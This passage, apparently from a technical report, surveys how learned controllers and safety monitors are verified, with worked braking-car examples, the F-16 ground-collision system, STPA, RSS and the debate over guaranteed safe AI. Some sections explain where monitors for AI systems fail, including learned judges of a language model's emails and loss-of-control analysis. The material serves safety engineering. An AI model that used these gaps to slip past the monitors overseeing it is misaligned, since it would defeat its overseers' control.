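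Kresse and colleagues also developed ReachECO, a procedure that repairs such a controller when verification fails. Forbidding the last action before a crash often isn't enough, because the car may already be going too fast to stop. ReachECO therefore works backwards:

1. It computes reachable sets, one decision at a time, until one of them might lead to an unsafe state.
2. It searches for a different action that keeps the system safe from there. If there is none, it goes back one decision and looks for a safe sequence that is one decision longer.
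3. It combines the changes it has found. Each cell can have only one action, so a solver looks for a choice that satisfies all the requirements and stays close to the original controller.
4. It repeats the verification from the earliest point that the changes could affect.

The repair is extra logic added to the circuit. It detects the changed cells from the threshold results, looks up a stored correction and adds it to the count. In every other cell the correction is zero, so the controller behaves exactly as before. In the cruise-control task, retraining a controller of the same type until it passed verification changed its output in 97% of situations, while the repair changed it in about 8%.

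ReachECO's soundness theorem states that if the procedure returns a controller, no path from the chosen starting states enters an unsafe state within the stated number of decisions, which is infinite in some cases. The theorem assumes that the computed sets include everything the physical system could do. If ReachECO returns "unknown", the controller may still be safe.

| Task | Before repair | Cells changed | Time to verify and repair |
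|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, five controllers | Collisions in 12% to 33% of 1,000 runs each | 91 on average | About 2 seconds |
| Spacecraft docking, three controllers | One unsafe in 24% of runs, two in none | 3,309 for the unsafe one, 5 and 0 for the others | 15 to 65 minutes |
| Steering around obstacles, one controller | No unsafe runs in 1,000 | 39 | 42 seconds |

All nine controllers eventually passed verification, and the repaired cruise controllers had no collisions in 1,000 runs each. The two-second figure depends on telling ReachECO in advance which states make a collision unavoidable. Without that information, cruise control took about 19 seconds. In the steering task, verification found a possible collision after three decisions, although none had occurred in 1,000 runs. The team couldn't tell whether this was a rare fault that the runs missed or a false alarm caused by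 the loose sets.

The cruise-control proof covers an unlimited time, but its model of the car is unrealistic. In the model, the car in front never changes speed, and the car behind can brake at 100 metres per second squared, more than twelve times the dry-road figure in the earlier braking example. The proof would still depend on this model even if the running circuit matched the verified circuit exactly.

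### Where testers found bugs in verified software

Most controllers also depend on ordinary software, including a compiler, which translates the code people write into instructions for a chip. If the compiler has a bug, a correct proof about the code may not hold for those instructions. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) describes Csmith, a tool that tests compilers with randomly generated programs. Over three years, its developers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong instructions for others.

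One of these compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main steps preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found bugs that made CompCert produce wrong instructions too, but they were in parts the proof didn't cover. The Csmith paper, as quoted in *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), reports that CompCert lacked the kind of bug found in the middle stages of all the other compilers. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Csmith could no longer make CompCert's development version produce wrong instructions.

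Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found a similar pattern in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that coordinate several computers over a network. Their developers had proved them correct with computer-checked proofs, but the team still found 16 bugs through testing and code review, some of which crashed servers. According to a passage from the paper quoted by Faria (2017) in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, the bugs were in the specifications, the tools, and the thin layer of code that connects the verified program to the operating system. In more than eight months of looking, the team found no bugs in the verified protocols, which are the rules the computers follow to coordinate.

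Course notes in MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* explain how a verified system can still fail. The specification may be too weak, for instance by allowing the system to carry out a request twice. The proof may also rest on a false assumption about how the operating system behaves.

Both studies are good evidence that proofs prevent bugs in the parts they cover, but weaker evidence that proof is the best use of a project's money. Jones (2017), replying to Faria, objected that Fonseca's team had compared the verified protocols with those of unverified systems. Jones thought the fair comparison was with systems that other teams had checked by different methods for the same cost.

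A verified braking network has similar weak points. Suppose its developers trained it on distances divided by 100, but the program that feeds it radar readings divides them by 10. The network then treats an obstacle 20 metres away as if it were 200 metres away, even though the proof about the network is still correct. Running the whole program on a few known readings would probably reveal this error quickly. The device might also load the wrong weights file, which attestation can help detect.

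### When the hardware changes the controller

A chip can also fail after engineers have verified the design and loaded it correctly. Radiation can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back, and if the bit is part of a weight, the chip then runs a network that nobody has verified. In a network that uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, the effect depends heavily on which bit flips. If a weight is 0.5, flipping its last bit changes it by about 0.00000006, but flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10^38.

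A flipped bit in a lookup table makes the table give the wrong answer for one of its 64 input combinations. If the table is in the last layer, this changes the final count by at most one. An error in an earlier table can spread to several later ones, and an error in a stored correction could change the action by much more.

For a small circuit, engineers could extend the proof to some of these faults. The cruise controllers have 256 trained tables, with 16,384 bits in total. At two seconds per check, verifying every version with one flipped table bit would take about nine hours. Some versions might fail, and the checks would not cover faults in the thresholds or wiring, or several bits flipping at once.

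Engineers more often add redundancy, such as extra bits that reveal and correct an error, or three copies of a circuit with the majority output used. This works well against random bit flips but less well against wear, which can damage every copy, as it did in one of the Boeing 717's engine controllers.

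## What can a separately verified safety monitor guarantee?

A proof about a particular network applies only to that network, so engineers have to repeat it whenever they retrain. They can avoid this by leaving the network unproved and verifying a safety monitor, a small component that checks each action the network proposes and overrides the unsafe ones. Control engineers call this design the Simplex architecture, aviation engineers usually call it runtime assurance, and researchers who train controllers by trial and error call it shielding. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that in Simplex a verified fallback has to take control while recovery is still possible, and the same requirement applies to the other two.

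### One cycle

A monitor that waits until the car is in danger may act too late, so it has to look ahead. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, gives a version that works like this for a braking car:

1. The monitor receives an estimate of the current state, here the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle.
2. The network proposes an action.
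3. The monitor uses a model of the plant to predict the state that this action leads to.
4. From that predicted state, it simulates the fallback, which is full braking. If the simulated car comes to rest without hitting anything, the predicted state is recoverable.
5. If the state is recoverable, the network's action goes through. Otherwise, the car brakes for this cycle.

Suppose the monitor runs ten times a second, and the brakes work instantly and slow the car at 8 metres per second squared. The network has missed an obstacle 30 metres ahead and keeps outputting an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared.

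| Cycle | Speed and gap now | Predicted speed and gap | Distance needed to stop from there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 m/s, 30.00 m | 20.2 m/s, 27.99 m | 25.50 m | Pass |
| 2 | 20.2 m/s, 27.99 m | 20.4 m/s, 25.96 m | 26.01 m | Override |
| 3 | 19.4 m/s, 26.01 m | 19.6 m/s, 24.06 m | 24.01 m | Pass |

In the second cycle, following the network would leave the car five centimetres short of the room it needs, so it brakes instead. In the third, it has slowed enough for the network to take over again. With a network this bad, the car would alternate between speeding up and braking until it stopped very close to the obstacle, which is unpleasant but safe.

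The recoverable states form an invariant, so a car that starts in one never crashes. The monitor allows the network's action only if the next state is recoverable. Otherwise the car brakes, and braking from a recoverable state leads to another recoverable state. Bastani's theorem therefore needs no assumptions about how the network chooses its actions.

Checking one state at a time also takes much less computation than verifying a controller for all states in advance, which can take time exponential in the number of state variables. If the monitor runs out of time, it can treat the state as unrecoverable and brake. The manoeuvre that brings the system to a safe stop can itself be learned, because the monitor simulates the result before relying on it. A poor manoeuvre therefore leads to more overrides rather than crashes. Only the last stage, which keeps the system safe once it has stopped,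 needs its own proof.

### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

Some monitors replace the simulation with a formula. A control barrier function h(x) gives each state x a safety margin, which is positive inside the permitted region and zero at its edge. The monitor accepts an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x),

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin would change under that action and α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it, and at zero it can't shrink at all. A system that starts inside the permitted region therefore never leaves it, provided that every permitted state offers at least one acceptable action.

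For the braking car, h can be the distance that would be left over after a full stop, d − v²/(2b). Working out dh/dt turns the condition into a cap on acceleration:

a ≤ b·(α·h/v − 1).

At 20 metres per second, with b = 8 and α = 1, a car 45 metres from the obstacle may hold its speed but not increase it. At 35 metres it must brake at 4 metres per second squared or harder, and at 25 metres it must brake fully. With α = 2, it could still hold its speed at 35 metres. If the network's output exceeds the cap, the monitor substitutes the nearest action that satisfies it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes such filters as changing the action only as much as the constraints require.

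As with barrier certificates, some researchers train a network to serve as h. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) does this without deriving a bound on the error of its learned barrier. It assesses the barrier in simulation, using measures including the false-safe rate, which is the share of states labelled safe from which the robot nevertheless leaves the permitted region. A monitor built this way may work well, but the theorem no longer applies to it, so the evidence for its safety comes from tests.

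### Which claims survive retraining

With a verified monitor, engineers can retrain the network every week without touching the argument that the car stops for obstacles. This holds only for the hazards that the monitor covers. Yang and colleagues propose a measure of how many that is:

coverage = critical hazards with a policy-independent barrier ÷ all critical hazards.

A hazard is critical if the risk assessment judged it intolerable. A barrier is policy-independent if it can act without relying on the learned policy. Examples include a safety-rated stop, a mechanical limit and a separately evaluated safety filter. The count for a self-driving version of the braking car might look like this:

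| Critical hazard | Independent barrier |
|---|---|
| Hits a stationary obstacle ahead | Braking monitor |
| Drives faster than its operating domain allows | Speed limiter |
| Moves off with a door open | Door interlock |
| Turns across a cyclist's path | None |
| Brakes hard for nothing with a lorry close behind | None |

Coverage is 3 out of 5 hazards, or 60%. After retraining, engineers may need new evidence about the cyclist and the lorry, but not about the other three hazards. They would have to re-examine those three if they changed the barriers, the barriers' sensors or timing, or the operating domain.

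The percentage is easy to misuse. If the team listed parked cars, walls and fallen trees as three separate obstacles, coverage would rise to 5 out of 7, or 71%, without any change to the car. Hazards that nobody listed don't lower the percentage. Yang and colleagues say the percentage doesn't measure remaining risk, and that a barrier is only as dependable as its sensing and timing. The list of uncovered hazards is probably more useful.

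Like the employees in Uber's test cars, a monitor makes it harder to find out how good the network is by itself. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, an intervention cuts short 12 of 500 test runs, and the other 488 end without a failure. Nobody knows how the 12 would have ended, so without the interventions the failure rate across all 500 runs could have been anywhere from 0 to 2.4%.

### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

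The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), one of the best-documented monitors in service, checks human pilots. It uses GPS and a digital terrain map to predict whether a fighter aircraft is about to hit the ground. According to Air Force Reserve Command, it acts as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile. An autopilot then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Acting this late lets pilots fly low on purpose, but leaves little room for error in the map or the prediction.

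Between 1992 and 2004, US Air Force pilots flew 34 F-16s into the ground, and 24 people died, according to DefenceTalk. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) says that Auto GCAS, an automatic ground collision avoidance system, entered service on F-16s in 2014 and had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots by its most recent confirmed save in July 2020. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the totals as 11 and 12. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes one rescue, in which a pilot lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre and the system rolled the aircraft upright.

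Ten aircraft saved in about six years is 1.7 a year, compared with 2.6 crashes a year in the earlier period. This suggests the system has prevented a large share of such crashes, although the number of aircraft and the hours they flew may have changed. A count of saves also leaves out the times the system failed. AFRL's statement that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal flights into terrain describes the system's capability, not an observed success rate.

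Auto GCAS does not prevent mid-air collisions, which account for about 24% of F-16 losses. AFRL developed a second system to prevent those and flight-tested it successfully in 2017. That system still wasn't in service when AFRL described it, before further tests planned for summer 2022, because it needed a fast, encrypted data link for sharing aircraft positions.

An accident in South Korea shows how a monitor can fail just when the danger it guards against arises. On 6 May 2023, an F-16 lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds after taking off from Osan Air Base. According to the U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, this made the navigation data invalid, and Auto GCAS failed at the same time. The pilot, flying in cloud with two horizon displays that disagreed, became disoriented and ejected 710 feet above the ground. The aircraft was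 destroyed on impact.

Auto GCAS is meant to prevent ground collisions, including those caused by disorientation. The investigators blamed the power loss and the weather, not the missing monitor, and with good navigation data the pilot might not have become disoriented. But the accident shows why engineers can't simply multiply failure rates. If the pilot and the monitor each failed once in 1,000 flights for unrelated reasons, both would fail on the same flight once in a million flights. A shared power supply or sensor can make joint failures far more common.

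Auto GCAS checks the aircraft's path, so it could work the same way with a learned controller in place of the pilot. AI already flies a modified F-16, the X-62, in tests. Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, reports that the aircraft used infrared data to guide itself into position against another jet. However, the safety record with human pilots would carry over only partly, because it depends on how often they need rescuing. If one rescue in 1,000 fails, a fleet that needs two rescues a year loses an aircraft every 500 years on average. If a network flies the fleet and needs two rescues a day, the fleet loses one about every 16 months. Retraining the network doesn't affect the theorem, but it can change the accident rate considerably, because real monitors sometimes fail.

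### When the monitor's assumptions fail

Bastani's theorem assumes that the plant behaves exactly as modelled, that perception is accurate and that the system starts in a safe state. Real brakes wear out, and Yang and colleagues give an example of how this affects a monitor. A robot moves at 1 metre per second towards a person who is approaching at 1.6 metres per second. With its original brakes, reaction time and sensors, the robot needs a separation of 1.90 metres to stop safely. If its braking weakens from 2.0 to 1.2 metres per second squared, its reaction time grows by 60 milliseconds and its position estimates get 10 centimetres worse, it needs 2.86 metres. A monitor that still uses the 1.90-metre figure would accept 2 metres, which is 86 centimetres too short.

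Large models add a timing problem. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one common kind of learned robot controller often makes only one or two decisions per second if engineers don't optimise it. At that rate, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 10 to 20 metres between decisions. Other models move so much data through a chip's memory that they can delay the sensor readings. The monitor therefore needs to keep its own schedule, preferably on its own processor, and to start the fallback if no proposal arrives in time.

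Accurate perception is often the weakest assumption. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tests a filter on a simulated robot arm whose learned policy takes camera images and verbal instructions. Of the runs that the evaluation flagged, 82% included recorded contact with a moving hazard when the robot had no filter, compared with 48% when it had one. These are shares of the flagged runs, not collision rates, but they show that contact still happened with the filter. The paper also compares a filter that protects only the end of the arm with one that covers several of its segments, which matters because an elbow can knock something over while the gripper stays clear of it.

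The fallback also has to be safe in the situation at hand. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that detecting a danger can't prevent harm unless it is possible to intervene in time. Full braking is unsafe on a level crossing or with a lorry close behind, even though a stationary car counts as safe in a model that contains only fixed obstacles. Similarly, a monitor could have correctly verified that Cruise's car was able to complete the pull-over manoeuvre in which it dragged a woman.

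### When nobody can write the limit

Engineers can build exact monitors for some hazards of a language model that operates a computer, even though it has no stopping distance. They can use the operating system's permissions to keep the model from deleting files outside one folder, and give it a payment card with a fixed limit. Permissions prevent such deletions more reliably than a program that reads each command, because a harmless-looking command can start a script that deletes files outside the folder.

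The idea of a recoverable state also applies here. If the computer saves a copy of the folder before every command, restoring the copy is a fallback, and the model can safely run any command that affects only that folder, provided somebody notices any damage while the copy still exists. Restoring a copy cannot undo an email or a payment. A monitor can block all emails and payments, which makes the model much less useful, or ask a person to approve each one, in which case safety depends on that person paying attention.

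The monitor still lets through actions that are permitted, irreversible and wrong, such as emailing a client the wrong price. Nobody can write a limit that rules these out, so they would appear in the hazard count as a critical hazard with no independent barrier.

Developers could have a second language model judge each email, and it might catch many mistakes, but this monitor is itself learned, and its false-safe rate comes from tests on a particular set of emails. Unlike an exact limit, which applies to every action a network could propose, a measured error rate applies only to proposals like those in the test, and retraining the first model can change what it proposes. The same problem affects conformal monitors, which use past data to set an alarm threshold with a guaranteed warning rate. Yang and colleagues note that this guarantee requires new cases to be statistically like the old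 ones, and that it covers the monitor's score, not the safety of the system.

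## How can anyone check that the specification is the right one?

A monitor enforces a limit that somebody chose, and a proof about a network shows that it meets a specification that somebody wrote. Formal tools can find some kinds of mistake in the specification itself:

- contradictions, such as a situation in which one rule requires a car to wait for a school bus and another requires it to drive on
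- gaps, meaning readings for which no rule determines the command
- a failure to imply another formal statement, such as a system requirement

None of these checks compares the specification with what people need, because nobody has stated all of that formally. If somebody did, a tool could compare the two statements, but people would then have to check the new one. For example, a tool can prove that a car that never moves satisfies the requirement never to hit a stationary obstacle, but a person has to recognize that nobody wanted such a car. Engineers therefore also look for mistakes in less formal ways, but none of these can show that they have found every mistake.

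### Asking when a command would be unsafe

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding missing requirements before an accident reveals them. Older methods mostly ask which parts could fail and how likely that is. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, start from the fact that accidents also happen when every part satisfies its requirements. In the version that Thomas (2020) teaches, the analysis has four steps:

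1. List the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and what counts as part of the system.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what sends commands to what, and which feedback comes back.
3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

A command can be unsafe in four ways. The table applies them to the full-braking command of the car from the start of the report.

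| How the command can be unsafe | Example | Possible new requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | An obstacle is ahead, but mud covers the radar | Detect a blocked radar and slow down |
| The controller gives it | The car would come to rest on a level crossing | Clear the rails before stopping, if there is room |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The road is slippery and the car can no longer stop | Brake earlier when the tyres have less grip |
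| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The controller releases the brakes with the obstacle still ahead | Hold the brakes until the driver takes over |

The last row exposes a gap in the component specification, which requires full braking whenever the distance divided by the closing speed is below two seconds. Suppose the car is moving at 20 metres per second, just under 40 metres from a parked lorry, and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. When it has slowed to 12 metres per second, it is about 24 metres away, which is two seconds again, so the specification no longer requires braking. Nor does it require braking once the car has stopped, because the closing speed is then zero. If the road slopes down, a network could release the brakes and let the car roll towards the lorry, relying on a radar accurate only to half a metre, and still meet the specification.

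In the fourth step, engineers look for causes. One is that the specification allows the early release. The radar might also lose the lorry at close range, cruise control might take over and speed the car up, or the brakes might weaken while the braking command continues. Rewriting the specification fixes only the first of these causes.

Leveson and Thomas, the main advocates of STPA, say that in every comparison it found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Finding these earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging, but the incidents had already happened, and knowing about them may have helped the engineers find the defects.

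The analysis can only be as complete as the diagram from step 2. If the diagram leaves out the lorry behind the car, the analysis won't consider how hard braking affects the lorry's driver. Thomas (2023) presents a more structured way to do the fourth step and lists as one benefit that the results depend less on who does the analysis, which suggests that results have varied between analysts.

A learned controller makes the fourth step harder, because engineers can't read its logic to see why it might give an unsafe command. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the steps to networks trained by trial and error. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. It derives its constraints by restating each hazard as a state that the system must not enter. Engineers then have a list of states to prevent, but those states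 are no easier to express as conditions on text and commands.

### Trying the specification on the world

Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. This worked until people took the cars on ferries. The device disabled the cars during the crossing, and they blocked the ferries until tow trucks removed them. The designers had assumed that a car moving with its engine off was being stolen. A reviewer who saw that assumption in writing could have asked when else it happens, and one who lived near a ferry would probably have known that it happens on ferries.

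Reviews like this are easy to run, but they depend on who takes part. Simulation can reveal consequences that no reviewer thought of, within the limits of the simulator. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out that a simulator can predict accidents accurately for one version of the driving software and not for the next. For example, the new version might occasionally make an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers. If it doesn't confuse the simulated drivers, the simulator won't show the crashes that follow.

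A staged release tests the specification on real people while limiting the damage. Suppose a bad rule causes a dangerous situation once every 100,000 miles, and each car drives 200 miles a day. Ten cars would produce one every 50 days, and 3,000 cars would produce six a day. The small fleet limits the harm, but it would take weeks to reveal a fault that the large fleet would reveal in hours.

The company also has to recognise the fault when it happens. If its cars record only violations of their specification, they won't record harm caused by following it. Useful field monitoring therefore includes signals from outside the specification, such as complaints, traffic citations, near misses reported by other drivers, and customers switching the system off. For example, school officials documented many of the incidents in which Waymo's cars passed stopped buses.

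### What the safety standards ask for

In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, including random hardware faults and software bugs. It would apply to a loose connector that disables the radar. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without any fault because the intended function is insufficient, such as when the radar works as designed and the car brakes hard for a manhole cover.

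Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues complained in 2017 that no standard covered the second kind of problem, so a car could satisfy ISO 26262 and still crash because of bad driving logic. ISO 21448 has since filled part of that gap. It divides scenarios into known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, 2019). Engineers try to discover unsafe scenarios and fix them, but they cannot count how many remain undiscovered.

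ISO 21448 covers many failures of trained components, because a network that misses a pedestrian in a dark coat is often running as its developers built it. A summary by the vendor Tudoor lists limited perception, incomplete specifications and gaps in the training data as common causes.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, builds on both standards and deals mainly with machine learning. It treats training data much like a component, which engineers have to specify, verify and validate. It also covers deriving requirements for trained components, virtual and physical testing, collecting data from cars in use, and reapproving a system after retraining. The aim is a convincing argument that no unreasonable risk remains, though people still have to judge how much risk is unreasonable.

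In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance that calls for comparable evidence under the name "learning assurance". Developers have to define the conditions in which a trained model will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and provide evidence that the model also works on data it wasn't trained on. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not more autonomous ones.

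These documents mainly set out what developers must do and what evidence they must produce. They don't contain a formula for safe driving that a verifier could check.

### Writing safe driving as formulas

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed such formulas under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The goal of RSS is a car that never causes an accident. RSS doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others can't escape if one of them swerves into it.

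*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) lists the five principles behind RSS. A car must not hit the car in front or cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way, and it must be careful where it can't see far. If it can avoid a crash without causing another, it must do so. For each driving situation, engineers turn the relevant principles into a condition the car can check at any moment and a response that keeps the car safe if begun while the condition holds.

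When one car follows another in a single lane, the condition is that the gap must be larger than

v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f).

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car might accelerate at a rate of up to a, and then it brakes at b_r. The front car brakes at no more than b_f. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, and the last gives the distance the front car covers while stopping. Hasuo's sample values are 0.3 seconds for ρ and 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b_r and b_f. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the result is 6 + 0.1 + 53 − 25, or about 34 metres.

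Hasuo proves that a car with a larger gap than this can always stop in time if it responds as the rule requires. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that RSS is safe for driving along a lane. Its method also turns the model into code that engineers can run in a simulator, and they can trace any crash they find there back to the formal model.

RSS turns "keep a safe distance" into a condition that a monitor can check many times a second and that investigators can check after a crash from recorded speeds and distances. But the theorem doesn't determine which values to use. If engineers assume that the rear car brakes at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the required gap shrinks from 34 metres to 16. With cars five metres long, a full lane at that speed could then carry about 3,400 cars an hour instead of 1,800, but the cars would have to brake harder,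 and there would be less allowance for worn brakes.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want developers and regulators to set the values together. RSS tries to draw a line between assertive and aggressive driving, which *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes as fundamentally social because it depends on what a society accepts. Even formal models of a competent driver differ. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compares several, including one, based on a UN regulation, that brakes at 6 metres per second squared after 0.35 seconds, and another that gradually increases its braking to 7.59 metres per second squared.

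Other values are physical facts that the car can't determine. Koopman and colleagues note that drivers can fit better brakes or tyres, so nobody can be sure how hard the car in front can brake. If it brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, a rear car that kept a gap of 34 metres could hit it at about 6 metres per second.

Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the original formula misses. Suppose a car follows a heavy lorry, both at 20 metres per second. The lorry brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The car holds its speed for one second and then brakes at 8. The formula gives 20 + 25 − 50 = −5 metres, so no minimum gap seems necessary, because the car stops in a shorter distance than the lorry. But the car gets 2 metres closer during its response time and another 2 metres closer before it slows to the lorry's speed. If it started 3 metres behind, it would hit the lorry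 while both were still moving.

Hasuo's proof excludes this case by assuming that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. The theorem is correct under that assumption, but an engineer who enters realistic values for a lorry can violate it without noticing. Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover the case. They also proposed dividing the operating domain into small regions, such as dry and flat or icy and steep, each with its own proof. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right region.

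RSS also needs a separate rule for every kind of driving situation, and Hasuo expects that writing a complete list will take enormous effort. Until then, Hasuo suggests using the available rules in a monitor and leaving other situations to the main controller.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to make this kind of argument for AI systems in general. They argue that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in very capable systems, and that developers should provide a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

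- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't

For a self-driving car, the specification could be a ranked set of rules, and the world model could be a set of scenarios covering other road users, the weather and the car's own parts. While the car drives, monitors would check whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they didn't, a backup system would take over and follow a smaller set of core rules.

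Dalrymple and colleagues concede that specifications get harder to write as systems become more general. To specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone has to define harm and model what people will do with the advice. A simpler measure that normally correlates with harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for that measure.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, objects that this only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent that time working out directly what could go wrong and why. Other critics add that no car or drone comes with a proof that it won't crash, although such a proof would be extremely valuable. They also argue that even perfect knowledge of the laws of nature wouldn't be enough, because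 predicting what a human body will do, for example, also requires detailed measurements of its current state.

Dalrymple and colleagues answered some of this in advance. Every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. It can also allow for a range of human behaviour without predicting which behaviour will occur, as RSS does with the braking of the car in front. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This last argument seems weaker than the others, because a system that causes harm needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a verifier has to cover every plan the system might choose.

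They also suggest including the model's own uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. With an ε of one in a million, the guarantee allows a failure in up to 3.5% of hours. Guaranteeing at most one failure in a billion hours, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest as a target for fatal accidents, would require an ε of about 3 in 100 trillion. The true failure rate could be much lower than the bound, but it is hard to imagine measurements that could establish an ε that small.

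The dispute is partly about how ambitious the specification should be. Hatfield-Dodds criticizes a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA-making machines must prove each sequence is safe for humans, which would require far more biology than anyone knows. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a narrower aim, a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. Developers could write that specification as a comparison with a list of those pathogens. A proof that the machine meets it wouldn't cover new pathogens, but it could still be worth having.

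Defenders of the programme also reply that engineers can design systems to be verifiable from the start, so nobody needs to verify arbitrary software. Omohundro and Tegmark, for instance, suggest replacing neural networks with conventional verified programs where possible. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doubts that it can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Where it can't, learned systems would still do those tasks, with the same risks.

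*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* defends a narrow version of the idea, which combines verified basic software, measured sensor failure rates, and a monitor that enforces RSS. Its claim originally excluded only sensor errors and road users who break the rules. A later edit added more exceptions, including pedestrians who jump into the road away from a crosswalk, other illegal acts, and meteors. These exceptions make the claim more accurate, but they arguably exclude cases like the death of the woman whom Uber's test car hit in Tempe. The guarantee is that the car won't be to blame, so it offers less to people who cross in the wrong place.

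The case for guarantees is strong for narrow, well-defined properties. But nobody has yet produced the world model or the specification for a general AI system that deals with people, and the critics' doubts seem justified.

### Is there a theorem against certifying general AI?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, claims that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. The argument rests on Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it gives an answer for every input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

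Gumbau Mezquita applies this to programs that rewrite themselves. The new theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next rewrite will leave its status as safe or unsafe unchanged. It assumes:

- programs with unlimited memory
- a definition of safety under which a program that never outputs anything is unsafe
- a kind of rewrite that makes at least one safe program unsafe and leaves the program without outputs unsafe
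- a verifier that must give a correct yes or no for every possible program

The theorem follows from these assumptions, but it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that no algorithm can predict whether a program already known to be safe will stay safe. In the paper's example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the rewrite removes every answer except the one for input 0. This makes every safe program unsafe, so a verifier that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The undecidable question is whether the original program was safe.

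A weaker version of the conclusion is true. Suppose the rewrite breaks a safe program only if the program outputs zero for some input. Then no algorithm can predict, for every safe program, whether the rewrite will break it, because that would require deciding whether an arbitrary program ever outputs zero.

Even so, engineers can use a verifier that returns "don't know" for some programs, and reject any update it can't prove safe. They would lose some good updates, as Gumbau Mezquita points out. They can also keep a verified monitor fixed while the network behind it changes. Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as giving up some generality, so the claim is mainly about systems that may rewrite themselves without limits. Few people would want such a system to control a car.

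Real computers also have finite memory, so an algorithm could in principle check everything a particular machine might do, although this could take impossibly long. The paper shows that checking all possible finite machines is undecidable, but a carmaker has to certify only the machines it sells. Gumbau Mezquita also states that the results don't show self-modifying systems are unsafe.

### What changes when proofs are cheap

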